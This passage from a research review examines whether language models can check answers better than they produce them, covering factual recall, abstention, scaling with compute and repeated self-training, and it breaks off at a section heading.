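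Other statements rest on definitions that few people have checked. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Xena reports no known careful check of the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A wrong definition would probably have made the list incorrect and the theorem impossible to prove, but someone would have to read the definitions to rule out an error that made the theorem too easy to prove.

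## Does checking help with factual recall?

A bare fact, unlike a written proof, has no steps for a verifier to examine. To judge whether Argentina won the 2022 World Cup final, a model apparently has to know who won, and a model that knows who won could have answered correctly in the first place. If so, checking can't improve answers to factual questions.

Song and colleagues similarly expected a model to answer a trivia question correctly only if its training had included the fact, so judging the answer would add little. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) offers some support, because models detected a larger share of false sentences where they also answered more questions correctly. Later experiments show that the argument is wrong in general, since models can recognize facts they can't produce, but it is nearly right when a model judges its own answers.

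### 3,610 questions and almost no gain

Song and colleagues used 3,610 items from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. They scored answers by the probability of "Correct" and applied two filters. The first kept the highest-scoring answers to each question, and the second kept those that scored at least 0.8. The table gives accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points for the Qwen-2 models. The last column gives the first filter's results on school mathematics.

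| Model size | Accuracy | Gap, highest-scoring answers | Gap, fixed cut-off | Gap on GSM8K, highest-scoring answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 6.51 | −0.06 | −0.05 | +3.39 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.87 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +5.27 |
| 7 billion | 29.09 | +0.79 | −0.05 | +4.66 |
| 72 billion | 41.45 | +0.28 | −0.05 | +2.38 |

The other 17 models did no better. Their gaps ranged from −2.31 to +0.76 points, and the first filter made all seven Qwen-1.5 models slightly less accurate.

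On factual questions, Song and colleagues tried only this way of asking for a judgment. They did not have the models write out a verdict or compare answers in a tournament, although both methods were often more reliable on mathematics. On GSM8K, for example, Qwen-1.5 32B lost 2.0 points with the first filter but gained 3.1 points with written verdicts. The choice of method can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same filter worked on mathematics for all four Qwen-2 models.

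Two other details may have hidden a small gain. The researchers used cut-offs that they had found to work well on mathematics, and they warn that the best cut-off may differ between tasks. They also counted an answer as right only if it was on a list of accepted answers, so a verifier that approved a correct answer in unlisted wording would have been marked wrong.

### Recognition without recall

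The World Cup argument treats knowing a fact as all or nothing, but people often recognize a name they couldn't recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found something similar in language models. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counted as having stored a fact if it could usually supply the missing detail when shown the passage leading up to it. It counted as knowing the fact only if it could also answer four questions about it without the passage.

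GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26% to 34% when they had to answer without reasoning first. Recall failed most often for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, close to the 99.5% for the most visited fifth. But it could recall 63.3% of the facts it had stored from the least visited pages, compared with 84.6% for the most visited.

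The direction of the question also matters. A model may know where Oasis played its first show, but fail to name the band that played its first show at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text, and 74% when the question reversed that order. In a multiple-choice test, however, the reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. The models could recognize the right name when they saw it, even if they couldn't recall it themselves.

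Multiple choice is an easy form of checking, because the right answer is always among the options and the model only has to pick it. Even so, these results undermine the World Cup argument. That argument holds for facts a model has never stored, but seeing a candidate answer can help a model recall a stored fact that it couldn't retrieve on its own.

### Learning to recognize before learning to recall

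Davidson and colleagues looked at how this difference arises in training. They taught 150 invented facts to eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One fact was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The training text stated each fact in ten ways and contained no questions. As training went on, the researchers asked each model to name the cure, and also asked whether Hoibalbali was the cure.

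All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. For a time, a model could judge statements clearly better than chance but almost never give the right answer itself. The gap usually closed with more training, though the smallest Phi-4 model still had one at the end. Training loss, the usual measure of progress, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

The false statements in this test were probably easy to reject. According to the paper's appendix, they paired an invented cure with a real disease, such as "Hoibalbali cures malaria." The researchers avoided using another invented disease because there would have been no definite right answer. So a model could do well just by noticing that the pairing was strange. That is a form of recognition, but it doesn't show the model could choose between two plausible cures.

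The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. The models' recall of the invented facts fell sharply, while their recognition of those facts declined more slowly and leveled off well above recall, especially in the larger models.

In a third experiment, they rewrote the training sentences to give each fact a new answer. The models soon gave only the new answer when asked for the fact, but when asked to verify an answer, they accepted both the new one and the old one. This makes sense, because the new text contained no statement that the old answer was wrong. So if such a model did produce an outdated answer, it would probably accept that answer when checking it.

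### Three stages of exposure

From these experiments, Davidson and colleagues concluded that a model needs to see a fact less often to recognize it than to recall it. This implies three regimes:

- **Too little data:** the model can neither recall nor recognize the fact.
- **A gap:** it can recognize the fact but not reliably recall it.
- **Convergence:** it can do both.

The researchers looked for the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models, using events from 2002 to 2024. They chose daily closing values of the S&P 500 stock index as facts with a lot of coverage in the training data, NBA basketball scores as facts with less, and winning lottery numbers as facts with very little. They couldn't see the training data, so they inferred coverage from the topic and date. Recent events tended to be in the convergence regime and older ones in the other two. The index values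 reached convergence earliest and the lottery numbers never fully reached it, which is the order their explanation predicts.

The next table averages the results over the three topics.

| Model | Facts recalled | True statements accepted | False statements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 36% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 17% |
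| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 44% |

Davidson and colleagues report that the gap is wider in smaller models, but that depends on the measure. GPT 5.4 Nano has the widest raw gap, 39 points, because it recalled nothing and 39% of its verdicts were right. A coin toss would have been right half the time. Nano accepted false statements more often than true ones, so filtering answers by its verdicts would be worse than not filtering them. The researchers' corrected measure, which subtracts the score a model would get by always giving the same verdict, shows that smaller models are worse at verification.

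The dependence on exposure is one reason why Davidson and colleagues separate factual gaps from two other kinds.

| Kind of gap | Example | Can researchers measure success objectively? | Can they trace the ability to particular training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Naming a capital city | Yes | Yes |
| Computational | Solving a Sudoku | Yes | Only with difficulty |
| Aesthetic | Writing a good poem | No | Probably even harder |

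The distinction helps explain why the gap can close for factual recall but remain for Sudoku. Repeating a fact often enough makes it as easy to recall as to recognize. Practice may make a model better at solving Sudoku puzzles, but finding a solution still takes more steps than checking one.

### Reasoning as another attempt to remember

Reasoning can help a model recall even a simple fact. In Calderon and colleagues' experiment, models trained for reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but failed to recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. This suggests that reasoning mostly helped them find information they already had, rather than work out the answer from other facts.

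Davidson and colleagues found no such benefit. When they raised GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium, the model still recalled 45% of the facts. It accepted more true statements (90% instead of 82%), but also slightly more false ones (39% instead of 36%). The results may differ because Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Davidson and colleagues compared two levels of it. Associations may also be less useful for recalling a stock price than the name of a band.

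A verifier that reasons about a candidate answer is also making another attempt to recall the right one. If it does better than a generator that had to answer immediately, the improvement may come from the extra reasoning rather than from checking. A fair test of written verdicts on facts would let the model reason in both roles.

### Whose answer is the model judging?

Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap because the facts in Natural Questions were already in the convergence regime. That is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of the Qwen-2 models, which answered at most 41% of the questions correctly. The explanation could still be right if each model had learned some of the facts very well and others not at all, with few in between.

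A simpler explanation is that the two studies tested different things. Davidson and colleagues gave the model a candidate answer from outside, which was right in half the cases. Song and colleagues had the model judge its own answers, so it saw the right answer only if it had already produced it. Recognition is most useful for facts that a model can't recall, but its own answers rarely include the right one in those cases.

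When asked for the score of a basketball game from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. Suppose two fans disagree about a score, one of them is right, and the model judges each claim independently. It will accept only the right score 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong score 2% of the time. Otherwise, it will accept both or neither. Asking about each score is therefore a much better way to settle the disagreement than asking for the score directly.

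It may seem that the model could improve its own answers just as much. Half of them are right, and it would accept 80% of those. If it accepted only 12% of its wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are right would be

precision = 0.5 × 0.80 / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 87%

But the 12% comes from false scores that the researchers made by randomly changing true ones by 1 to 10 points. The model's own mistakes are probably harder for it to reject, because it has already used what it knows to produce them. Suppose the home team won 102–95, and the model remembers only that the home team won a fairly close game. A random change might turn the score into 94–99, which the model can reject because the wrong team wins. The model's own guess might be 101–96, which fits everything it remembers.

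Davidson and colleagues did not test how often GPT 5.4 accepts its own wrong scores. In the earlier experiments on the Game of 24 and on planning, GPT-4 accepted its own wrong answers about 3.5 times as often as wrong answers the researchers had written. If the same ratio applied here, GPT 5.4 would accept 42% of its own wrong scores, and precision would be 66% instead of 87%. If it accepted 80% of them, filtering would not improve precision at all.

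### Errors that feel like memories

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) examined what happens inside two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, when they give wrong answers, and found some evidence that a model's own errors are hard to spot. A model may answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together in its training data. This mistake differs from inventing a birthplace for someone the model has learned nothing about.

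To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the point where the model produces its answer. They called an error "associated" if this changed the model's output more than it did on average for correct answers, because the error then depended on something the model had learned about the person. About 16% of Llama's errors were associated, and these were more common for well-known subjects.

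The researchers then tried to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activations, the probability of its answer or the popularity of the subject. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores were 0.86 to 0.93 for Llama's unassociated errors, but only 0.48 to 0.69 for its associated errors. When a false answer comes from a strong association, the network processes it much as it would a correctly recalled fact.

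This experiment did not ask the models to judge answers, so it is only indirect evidence about self-verification. Davidson and colleagues found a similar weakness when models do judge answers. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a certain song had held a certain position on Billboard's weekly chart of popular songs in a certain week. The models rejected random songs from the top ten more reliably than songs that had held the position a week earlier or later. False answers are harder to reject when they are closely connected to the question, as a model's own mistakes usually are.

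In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) give an example of how checking can help without solving the problem. They asked Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same code. The table shows how likely the model was to write each answer, and how likely it was to call that answer true when asked.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" |
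|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | almost 0 | 0.980 |
| BMW engines | no | almost 0 | 0.245 |
| Stellantis | no | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The model would almost never write the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", but it rated that answer as highly as any other when shown it. That is a large improvement over producing the answer unaided. However, the model gave the wrong answer "BMW Group" the same score, so picking the highest-scoring answer would still mean guessing between the two.

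### Choosing among 1,000 answers

Gekhman and colleagues also measured how much choosing better among a model's answers could improve accuracy. They asked three open models about 1,700 questions on authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They tried several ways of choosing one answer, and the most successful used a probe trained to recognize right answers from the model's activations. The table gives average accuracy.

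| Way of choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 13.3% |
| Single answer at temperature zero | 21.2% |
| Most common answer | 22.0% |
| Most probable answer | 22.3% |
| Answer rated highest by the probe | 23.7% |
| Perfect choice | 44.3% |

The size of the gain depends on the baseline. Song and colleagues measure the gap from the average accuracy of the samples, and by that standard the probe gained 10.4 points. But a single answer at temperature zero achieves most of that gain with far less computation, and the probe gained only 1.4 points over picking the most probable answer. The probe was also trained on other questions with known answers, an advantage that a model checking itself doesn't have.

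The comparison didn't include choosing the answer with the highest probability of "True". In a separate test, that probability ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the probability of writing the answer did, for every model and type of question. This is good evidence that models can judge some facts better than they can produce them. But it doesn't show that the right answer would often rank first, as the Volvo example illustrates.

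For 56% of the questions, none of the model's 1,000 answers was right, so choosing among them better could not have helped. When the researchers added the right answer to the list, the probe's accuracy rose from 23.7% to 32.0%. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

### Knowing when not to answer

A model may be able to detect that its answer is unreliable even when it can't find a better one. Suppose it gives the same wrong answer to a question every time, but rates that answer only 20% likely to be true. There is no better answer to choose, but the low rating is a good reason to respond "I don't know".

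Suppose GPT 5.4 always gave the same score for each basketball game, and half of its scores were correct. Drawing more answers would not help. But if it checked its answers and accepted 80% of the correct ones and 12% of the wrong ones, it could withhold those it rejected. It would then answer for 46% of the games, and about 87% of those answers would be correct.

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that models can partly judge their own answers, but this may reflect only an ability to tell easy questions from hard ones. The verifier in the earlier example had that ability but could not tell right answers from wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question before seeing any proposed answer. These predictions partly carried over to new kinds of questions, but the probabilities were less accurate there.

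Cheang and colleagues' results suggest that models can learn to use such signals. They trained Llama to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors. It then declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. It declined only 28% of the questions with associated errors. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it still declined only 33% of those questions.

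A model may have useful information about its own reliability but not act on it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave 12 versions of small open models a scoring rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns nothing, and declining to answer earns a stated amount t. A model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering, so it should answer only if p is greater than t.

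With t at 0.75, all 12 versions scored worse than they would have by declining every question. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. But with that line in the prompt, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the suggestion that they could decline, not to the reward for declining. When forced to answer, they were right 35% to 61% of the time, so with t at 0.5 they were declining many questions they should have answered.

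Moon also tested whether the models simply lacked a good estimate of p, the probability that a candidate answer was correct. He gave them p, so they only had to compare it with the threshold, but they still barely responded to the threshold. This suggests that they failed to apply the rule, whether or not they also lacked self-knowledge.

An outside program can make the comparison instead. Moon took each model's probability of "True", adjusted it using questions with known answers, and had a program decline to answer whenever the result was below t. When t was 0.5, the program clearly did better than the models did when deciding for themselves under the "I abstain" instruction. But when he made the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the program did worse than the models when t was 0.75. Using such a score therefore requires known answers to questions like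 the ones the system will be given.

Larger models show more sign of adjusting their behavior to how well they can recall a topic. In Davidson and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined most often to recall lottery numbers, less often for basketball scores, and least often for stock prices, and it declined more on the topics where it was less accurate. The GPT 5.4 models also declined more often on harder topics. But no model in the study declined to judge a statement. In one response about a 2002 lottery draw, the model wrote that it had no access to a database of past results, assumed that the numbers in the question were right, and accepted them.

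## How does the gap change with pretraining compute?

Song and colleagues found that on mathematics, models pretrained with more compute could achieve a larger share of their possible improvement by checking their own answers. On trivia questions, however, models of every size gained almost nothing from filtering their answers.

Pretraining compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to pretrain a model. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10^22 operations.

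### The trend on school mathematics

The trend appeared when base models wrote a short justification and then scored each answer from 1 to 10. The table shows results on GSM8K for three model families, with a cut-off score of 8. The gap is in percentage points and the other figures are in percent. In the last column, each answer's score was the probability of the word "Correct", and the filter kept the highest-scoring answers to each question.

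| Model | Accuracy | Gap, written score | Relative gap, written score | Relative gap, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3 | −0.01 | −0.1 | −1.6 |
| Qwen-1.5 1.8B | 32.8 | 0.95 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Qwen-1.5 4B | 50.2 | 2.14 | 6.9 | 9.3 |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2 | 1.84 | 5.5 | 15.8 |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9 | 1.69 | 8.0 | −15.5 |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | 70.3 | 1.84 | 8.4 | −6.7 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6 | 2.47 | 15.0 | 18.7 |
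| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 48.8 | 2.78 | 10.0 | 10.3 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4 | 1.97 | 13.7 | 19.7 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7 | 2.08 | 14.3 | 13.0 |
| Llama-2 7B | 11.6 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Llama-2 13B | 21.6 | 0.97 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama-2 70B | 48.4 | 3.44 | 12.2 | 9.5 |

With written scores, the relative gap rose with every increase in model size except from Qwen-1.5 4B to 7B. In Yi-1.5, it rose from 6.6% at 6 billion parameters to 14.3% at 9 billion and 16.7% at 34 billion. Between the smaller and larger models, it rose from 6.2% to 13.2% in Llama-3 and from 7.0% to 12.7% in Llama-3.1. For MATH, the paper shows the trend only in graphs, which cover the Qwen families and Llama-2. The trend in Qwen-1.5 was the same at temperatures of 0.5 and 1 as at 0.7, except for one model at 1.

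Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap follows a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

relative gap = a + b × ln(compute)

When the relative gap grows linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute, each doubling of compute adds the same number of points to the gap. The line's constants, a and b, differ between model families.

The result depends heavily on how the model is asked for a judgment. Written yes-or-no verdicts gave a similar rise, but using the probability of "Correct" gave erratic results, with a relative gap of 15.8% for Qwen-1.5 7B and −15.5% for Qwen-1.5 14B. Tournaments were also unreliable, with a relative gap of 15.0% for Llama-3.1 8B and −1.0% for Llama-3.1 70B.

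Song and colleagues also conclude that the smallest models cannot improve themselves by checking, naming Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B. None of the three gained more than 0.64 points at this cut-off when the filter used written scores. But Qwen-2 0.5B gained 3.4 points when the filter used the probability of "Correct", so the conclusion is too strong. Small models may fail to write a useful verdict even when their probabilities contain some information about which answers are right.

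### Why the gap in points did not rise

The gap in percentage points showed no such trend, and in the Qwen-2 family the 1.5B model had the largest gap. An example with two invented models shows how both results can hold. It treats all questions as equally hard to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before filtering | 40% | 90% |
| Accuracy after filtering | 46% | 93% |
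| Gap | 6 points | 3 points |
| Room for improvement | 60 points | 10 points |
| Relative gap | 10% | 30% |

The large model gains half as many points from filtering as the small one, but its gain is three times as large as a share of its room for improvement. The points usually matter more when deciding whether filtering is worth the extra computation, and the trend gives no reason to expect a larger model to gain more points.

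The relative gap also closely followed accuracy, and higher accuracy can raise the gap even if the verifier is no better. Across all 21 models in the tables, GSM8K accuracy and the relative gap with written scores had a correlation of 0.90. Qwen-2 1.5B was more than twice as accurate as Llama-2 13B and had a relative gap more than five times as large, though Llama-2 13B has almost nine times as many parameters. The relative gap may therefore depend mainly on how good a model is at the task, and compute may matter because it makes models better.

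### How far to trust the straight line

The direction of the trend is unlikely to be due to chance. Three unrelated numbers come out in ascending order one time in six, and four do so one time in 24. The figures for Qwen-2, Llama-2 and Yi-1.5 were all in ascending order, which would happen by chance one time in 864.

There is much less evidence that the line is straight. Meta trained the three Llama-2 models on the same amount of text, so their compute is roughly proportional to their size. The relative gap rose by 1.6 points per doubling of compute from 7B to 13B, and by 4.3 from 13B to 70B. Qwen-2's gap grew more slowly at larger sizes. Assuming its three larger models were also trained on equal amounts of text, the gap rose by 1.7 points per doubling from 1.5B to 7B and only 0.2 from 7B to 72B. Three or four models per family are too few to tell a real bend from noise. The line also has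 to flatten eventually, since a relative gap cannot exceed 100%.

Fitting a reliable scaling law takes far more data. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied how compute affects the chance of solving a mathematical problem at least once in k attempts. They used eight sizes of the Pythia model with eight checkpoints each, covering about five orders of magnitude of compute. Even then, their forecasts for the largest model were reliable only if the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of its compute. They chose Pythia because families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 3 either have too few intermediate checkpoints or lack published figures for how much text each model was trained on.

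Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure this gap, which could be easier or harder to predict than accuracy. But their results are a good reason not to extrapolate from a few models from 2023 and 2024 to the much larger ones of 2026. Measuring the gap at many checkpoints of one model would be a better test. It would also separate the effect of more training text from the effect of more parameters, since models in the same family differ in compute mostly because they differ in parameter count.

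The trend may not hold for instruction-tuned models, which are the ones most people use. When Song and colleagues repeated the experiment on such models, they found no steady rise in the gap for Qwen-1.5-Chat on GSM8K or Qwen-2.5-Instruct on MATH. They did find one for Llama-2-Chat, but that result comes from only three models.

### Stronger verifiers and stronger generators

When a model checks its own answers, switching models changes both the generator and the verifier. To separate the two effects, Song and colleagues paired every Qwen-2 generator with every Qwen-2 verifier. The table shows the gap, in points, on GSM8K with written scores.

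| Generator | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.64 | 2.36 | 5.06 | 21.60 |
| 1.5B | 0.10 | 2.78 | 3.79 | 15.14 |
| 7B | −1.35 | 1.55 | 1.97 | 5.30 |
| 72B | −3.09 | 0.67 | 1.04 | 2.28 |

A stronger verifier widened the gap for every generator, but a weak one could reduce accuracy. The 0.5B verifier lowered the 72B generator's accuracy by 3.09 points, or by 4.10 when the judgment came from the probability of "Correct". With that method, even the 1.5B verifier lowered the 72B generator's accuracy by 1.51 points.

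A stronger generator, by contrast, narrowed the gap, with one small exception. This is partly because a more accurate generator leaves less room for improvement. But the 72B verifier also achieved a smaller share of the possible improvement with the larger generators. The gap divided by the generator's error rate was 29% for the 0.5B generator, 30% for the 1.5B, 22% for the 7B and 12% for the 72B itself. If the verifier had accepted the same fraction of right answers and the same fraction of wrong answers from every generator, this share would have risen with the generator's accuracy. So the stronger generators' errors must have been harder to detect.

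These two effects explain why the gap in points stays flat when the generator and verifier both grow. The 7B model gains 1.97 points from checking its own answers. Replacing the verifier with the 72B model adds 3.33 points, and replacing the generator too subtracts 3.02. The relative gap still rises a little, because the room for improvement shrinks from 23.6 points to 18.3. This rise may not continue, since the relative gap would fall if the difficulty of detecting errors grew faster than verifiers improved.

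The generator's size mattered less in the Llama-2 family. The 70B verifier added 4.51 points to the 7B generator's score, 4.96 to the 13B's and 3.44 to its own. All three generators were right less than half the time, so perhaps even the largest made many obvious mistakes for the verifier to catch.

The systems with the largest gaps in the grid are not the most useful. The 0.5B generator reaches 47.8% accuracy with the 72B verifier, but the 72B model answers 81.7% of the questions correctly by itself. Anyone who can run the large model as a verifier will usually get better results by using it to answer the questions directly.

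Zhou and colleagues found both effects in later models that had also been trained to follow instructions. They tested 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o, and used each as both generator and verifier. When the generator was stronger, verifiers caught far fewer of its wrong answers and accepted only slightly more of its right ones. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking them, but the relationship was steady only on problems of medium difficulty. On easy problems, solving ability made little difference, and on hard ones it helped only once it passed a certain level.

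When the generator was strong, GPT-4o was therefore hardly more useful as a verifier than Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o helped weaker generators most. When it checked answers from Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B, the difference in accuracy between the two shrank by 75.7%.

### Training on accepted answers, again and again

If filtering improves a model's answers, the model can train on the accepted ones, answer the questions again and repeat the process. Song and colleagues did this with four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7B to 72B, using written yes-or-no verdicts to filter answers on GSM8K. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every size. On MATH, it took about four rounds. More pretraining compute therefore didn't lead to more rounds of improvement.

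A hypothetical question shows why the gains stop. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of two wrong answers 30% of the time. When checking, it accepts the right answer and one of the wrong ones. After training on the accepted answers, it gives the right answer 57% of the time and the accepted wrong answer 43% of the time. Checking again changes nothing, because the model now accepts every answer it gives.

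Real verdicts are less clear-cut, so the process usually takes more than one round. When Qwen-1.5 7B scored answers by the probability of "Correct", though, its gap fell to near zero after the first round. Song and colleagues found that this method tends to raise or lower accuracy on a question sharply, whereas written verdicts improve accuracy slightly on most questions.

The answers also became less varied. With each round, the chance of getting at least one right answer rose when few samples were drawn but fell when many were. For example, a model might answer a hard question correctly 5% of the time but reject that answer when checking, and the other 95% of the time give a wrong answer that it accepts. Before training, 128 samples would almost certainly include the right answer, but after training on the accepted answers, none would.

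To find out why the 7B model's answers had lost variety, Song and colleagues trained it with two other verifiers. The answers lost no variety when the researchers filtered them with the answer key. With Qwen-1.5 72B as the verifier, they lost variety again, because the larger model also accepted some wrong answers and training concentrated on those. So the loss came from the verifier's mistakes rather than from repeated training itself.

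A model that has stopped improving under one kind of training may still improve under another. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a generator that had stopped improving under reinforcement learning. In further training, it criticized its own answers and learned from its own corrections, without seeing any reference solutions. Its first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8%.

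### Equations for the plateau

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes this slowdown with a pair of equations. The paper measures ability by a model's uncertainty instead of its accuracy. Uncertainty is higher when the model assigns lower probability to its own answers.

The solver uncertainty, U_s, is the average over single sampled answers. For the verifier uncertainty, U_v, the model samples 16 answers to each question, scores them, discards the low-scoring ones and picks the answer with the highest probability per token. It then trains on the answers it picked. The gap is G = U_s − U_v, and the equations are

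dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b)

dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b)

Here t is the number of passes through the training questions, and α is larger than β because the solver improves faster. Subtracting one equation from the other and solving for G gives

G(t) = b/k + (G₀ − b/k) × e^(−k(α−β)t)

where G₀ is the gap at the start. For example, let U_s start at 50 and U_v at 40, with α = 0.3, β = 0.1, k = 1 and b = 2. The gap starts at 10 and approaches 2, and the part above 2 halves about every 3.5 passes. The solver's uncertainty levels off at 38. If U_v had started at 35, it would have leveled off at 30.5, so a larger gap at the start leads to more improvement.

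Sun and colleagues trained three small Phi models and Llama-3.2-3B for ten passes. The curves fitted well, explaining more than 90% of the variation for Phi-4-mini. But many processes that slow down over time produce curves of this shape, so the fit is only weak evidence for the mechanism. The researchers took the form of the equations from potential energy in physics rather than deriving it from how networks learn.

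Their prediction that some gap may remain forever is also doubtful. They first assume that the force driving improvement disappears only when the gap is zero, which implies that the gap would keep shrinking toward zero, though perhaps very slowly. The leftover gap, b/k, appears when they replace that force with a straight-line approximation.

Accuracy usually rose as uncertainty fell, but for Phi-3.5-mini on MATH, accuracy eventually fell along with uncertainty. Sun and colleagues suspect that the model was training on wrong answers it was confident about. Variety also shrank, as it did in the experiments of Song and colleagues.

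One of their comparisons used three versions of a one-billion-parameter model to separate the effect of training from that of size. The version with only pretraining and basic fine-tuning started with the largest gap and improved fastest. The version that had also been through extra mathematical training and reinforcement learning improved most slowly. This suggests that, at a fixed size, later training can reduce the gap a model had after pretraining.

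### Training newer models on their own verdicts

Recent self-training experiments give mixed evidence on the effect of model size. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on answers they had generated and checked themselves. The table shows the average improvement in points.

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.2 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
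| Qwen3-8B | 4.6 | 2.7 | 5.0 |

*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) used a model's own checks to guide reinforcement learning and reports larger gains for larger Qwen models, though only the gains in coding rose steadily with size. First-attempt accuracy improved at every size. The chance of at least one right answer among several attempts rose most for the 4B and 8B models. For the 0.6B and 1.7B models, that chance rose on two tests and fell slightly on two others.

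Neither experiment directly tests the original trend. Both measured models after training instead of filtering the models' answers, and both reported gains in points, a measure on which Song and colleagues found no trend.

The choice of measure also explains part of an apparent conflict with Lu and colleagues. Among 21 models with further training, they found that better solvers did not gain more from checking their own answers, which they noted seems to contradict the compute trend. But verifier gain is also measured in points, so a flat result is what we would expect from Song and colleagues' figures.

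But the measure is unlikely to explain everything. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, older families such as Llama3 and Qwen2.5 still gained from checking their own answers, while the newer reasoning models, which solved problems better, gained almost nothing.

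## Why do strong reasoning models gain little from checking themselves?

The reasoning models that Lu and colleagues tested may have made only tiny gains because reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, leaving few errors for a separate check to correct. Another possible explanation is that models tend to accept answers that resemble their own, including wrong ones.

### Who wrote the answer

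Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. Sixteen were base models, and the other 21, which had further training, came from the Llama3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. The DeepSeek models were Qwen models trained on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Three of the benchmarks were generated puzzles: small logical formulas, 9-by-9 Sudoku grids with 12 missing digits, and products of 4-by-4 matrices. The other six covered school and competition mathematics, everyday knowledge, graduate-level science, and exam questions in the natural and social sciences.

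The checking prompt told the model to act as a teacher marking a student's answer, reason in writing, and then give a verdict. It didn't identify which model had written the answer. Each model judged its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from other families. Lu and colleagues counted a base model and its trained version as belonging to different families.

Verifier gain is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's accuracy. It was smallest when models judged their own answers and usually largest when they judged answers from other model families. Better solvers judged answers correctly more often, but they did not gain more from checking their own. They accepted wrong answers from themselves or their own family more often than weaker solvers did, but accepted wrong answers from other families slightly less often.

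This comparison doesn't separate which model wrote an answer from how accurate that model is. The average model from another family is weaker than the strongest verifiers, so it makes more errors, and more obvious ones. Even within the Qwen-2 family, Song and colleagues' largest verifier improved the smallest model's accuracy far more than its own. Strong verifiers would therefore gain more from judging other families even if they judged every model's answers in the same way. A fairer test would compare each model's verdicts on its own answers and on those of an equally accurate model from another family.

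### What the word "wait" shows

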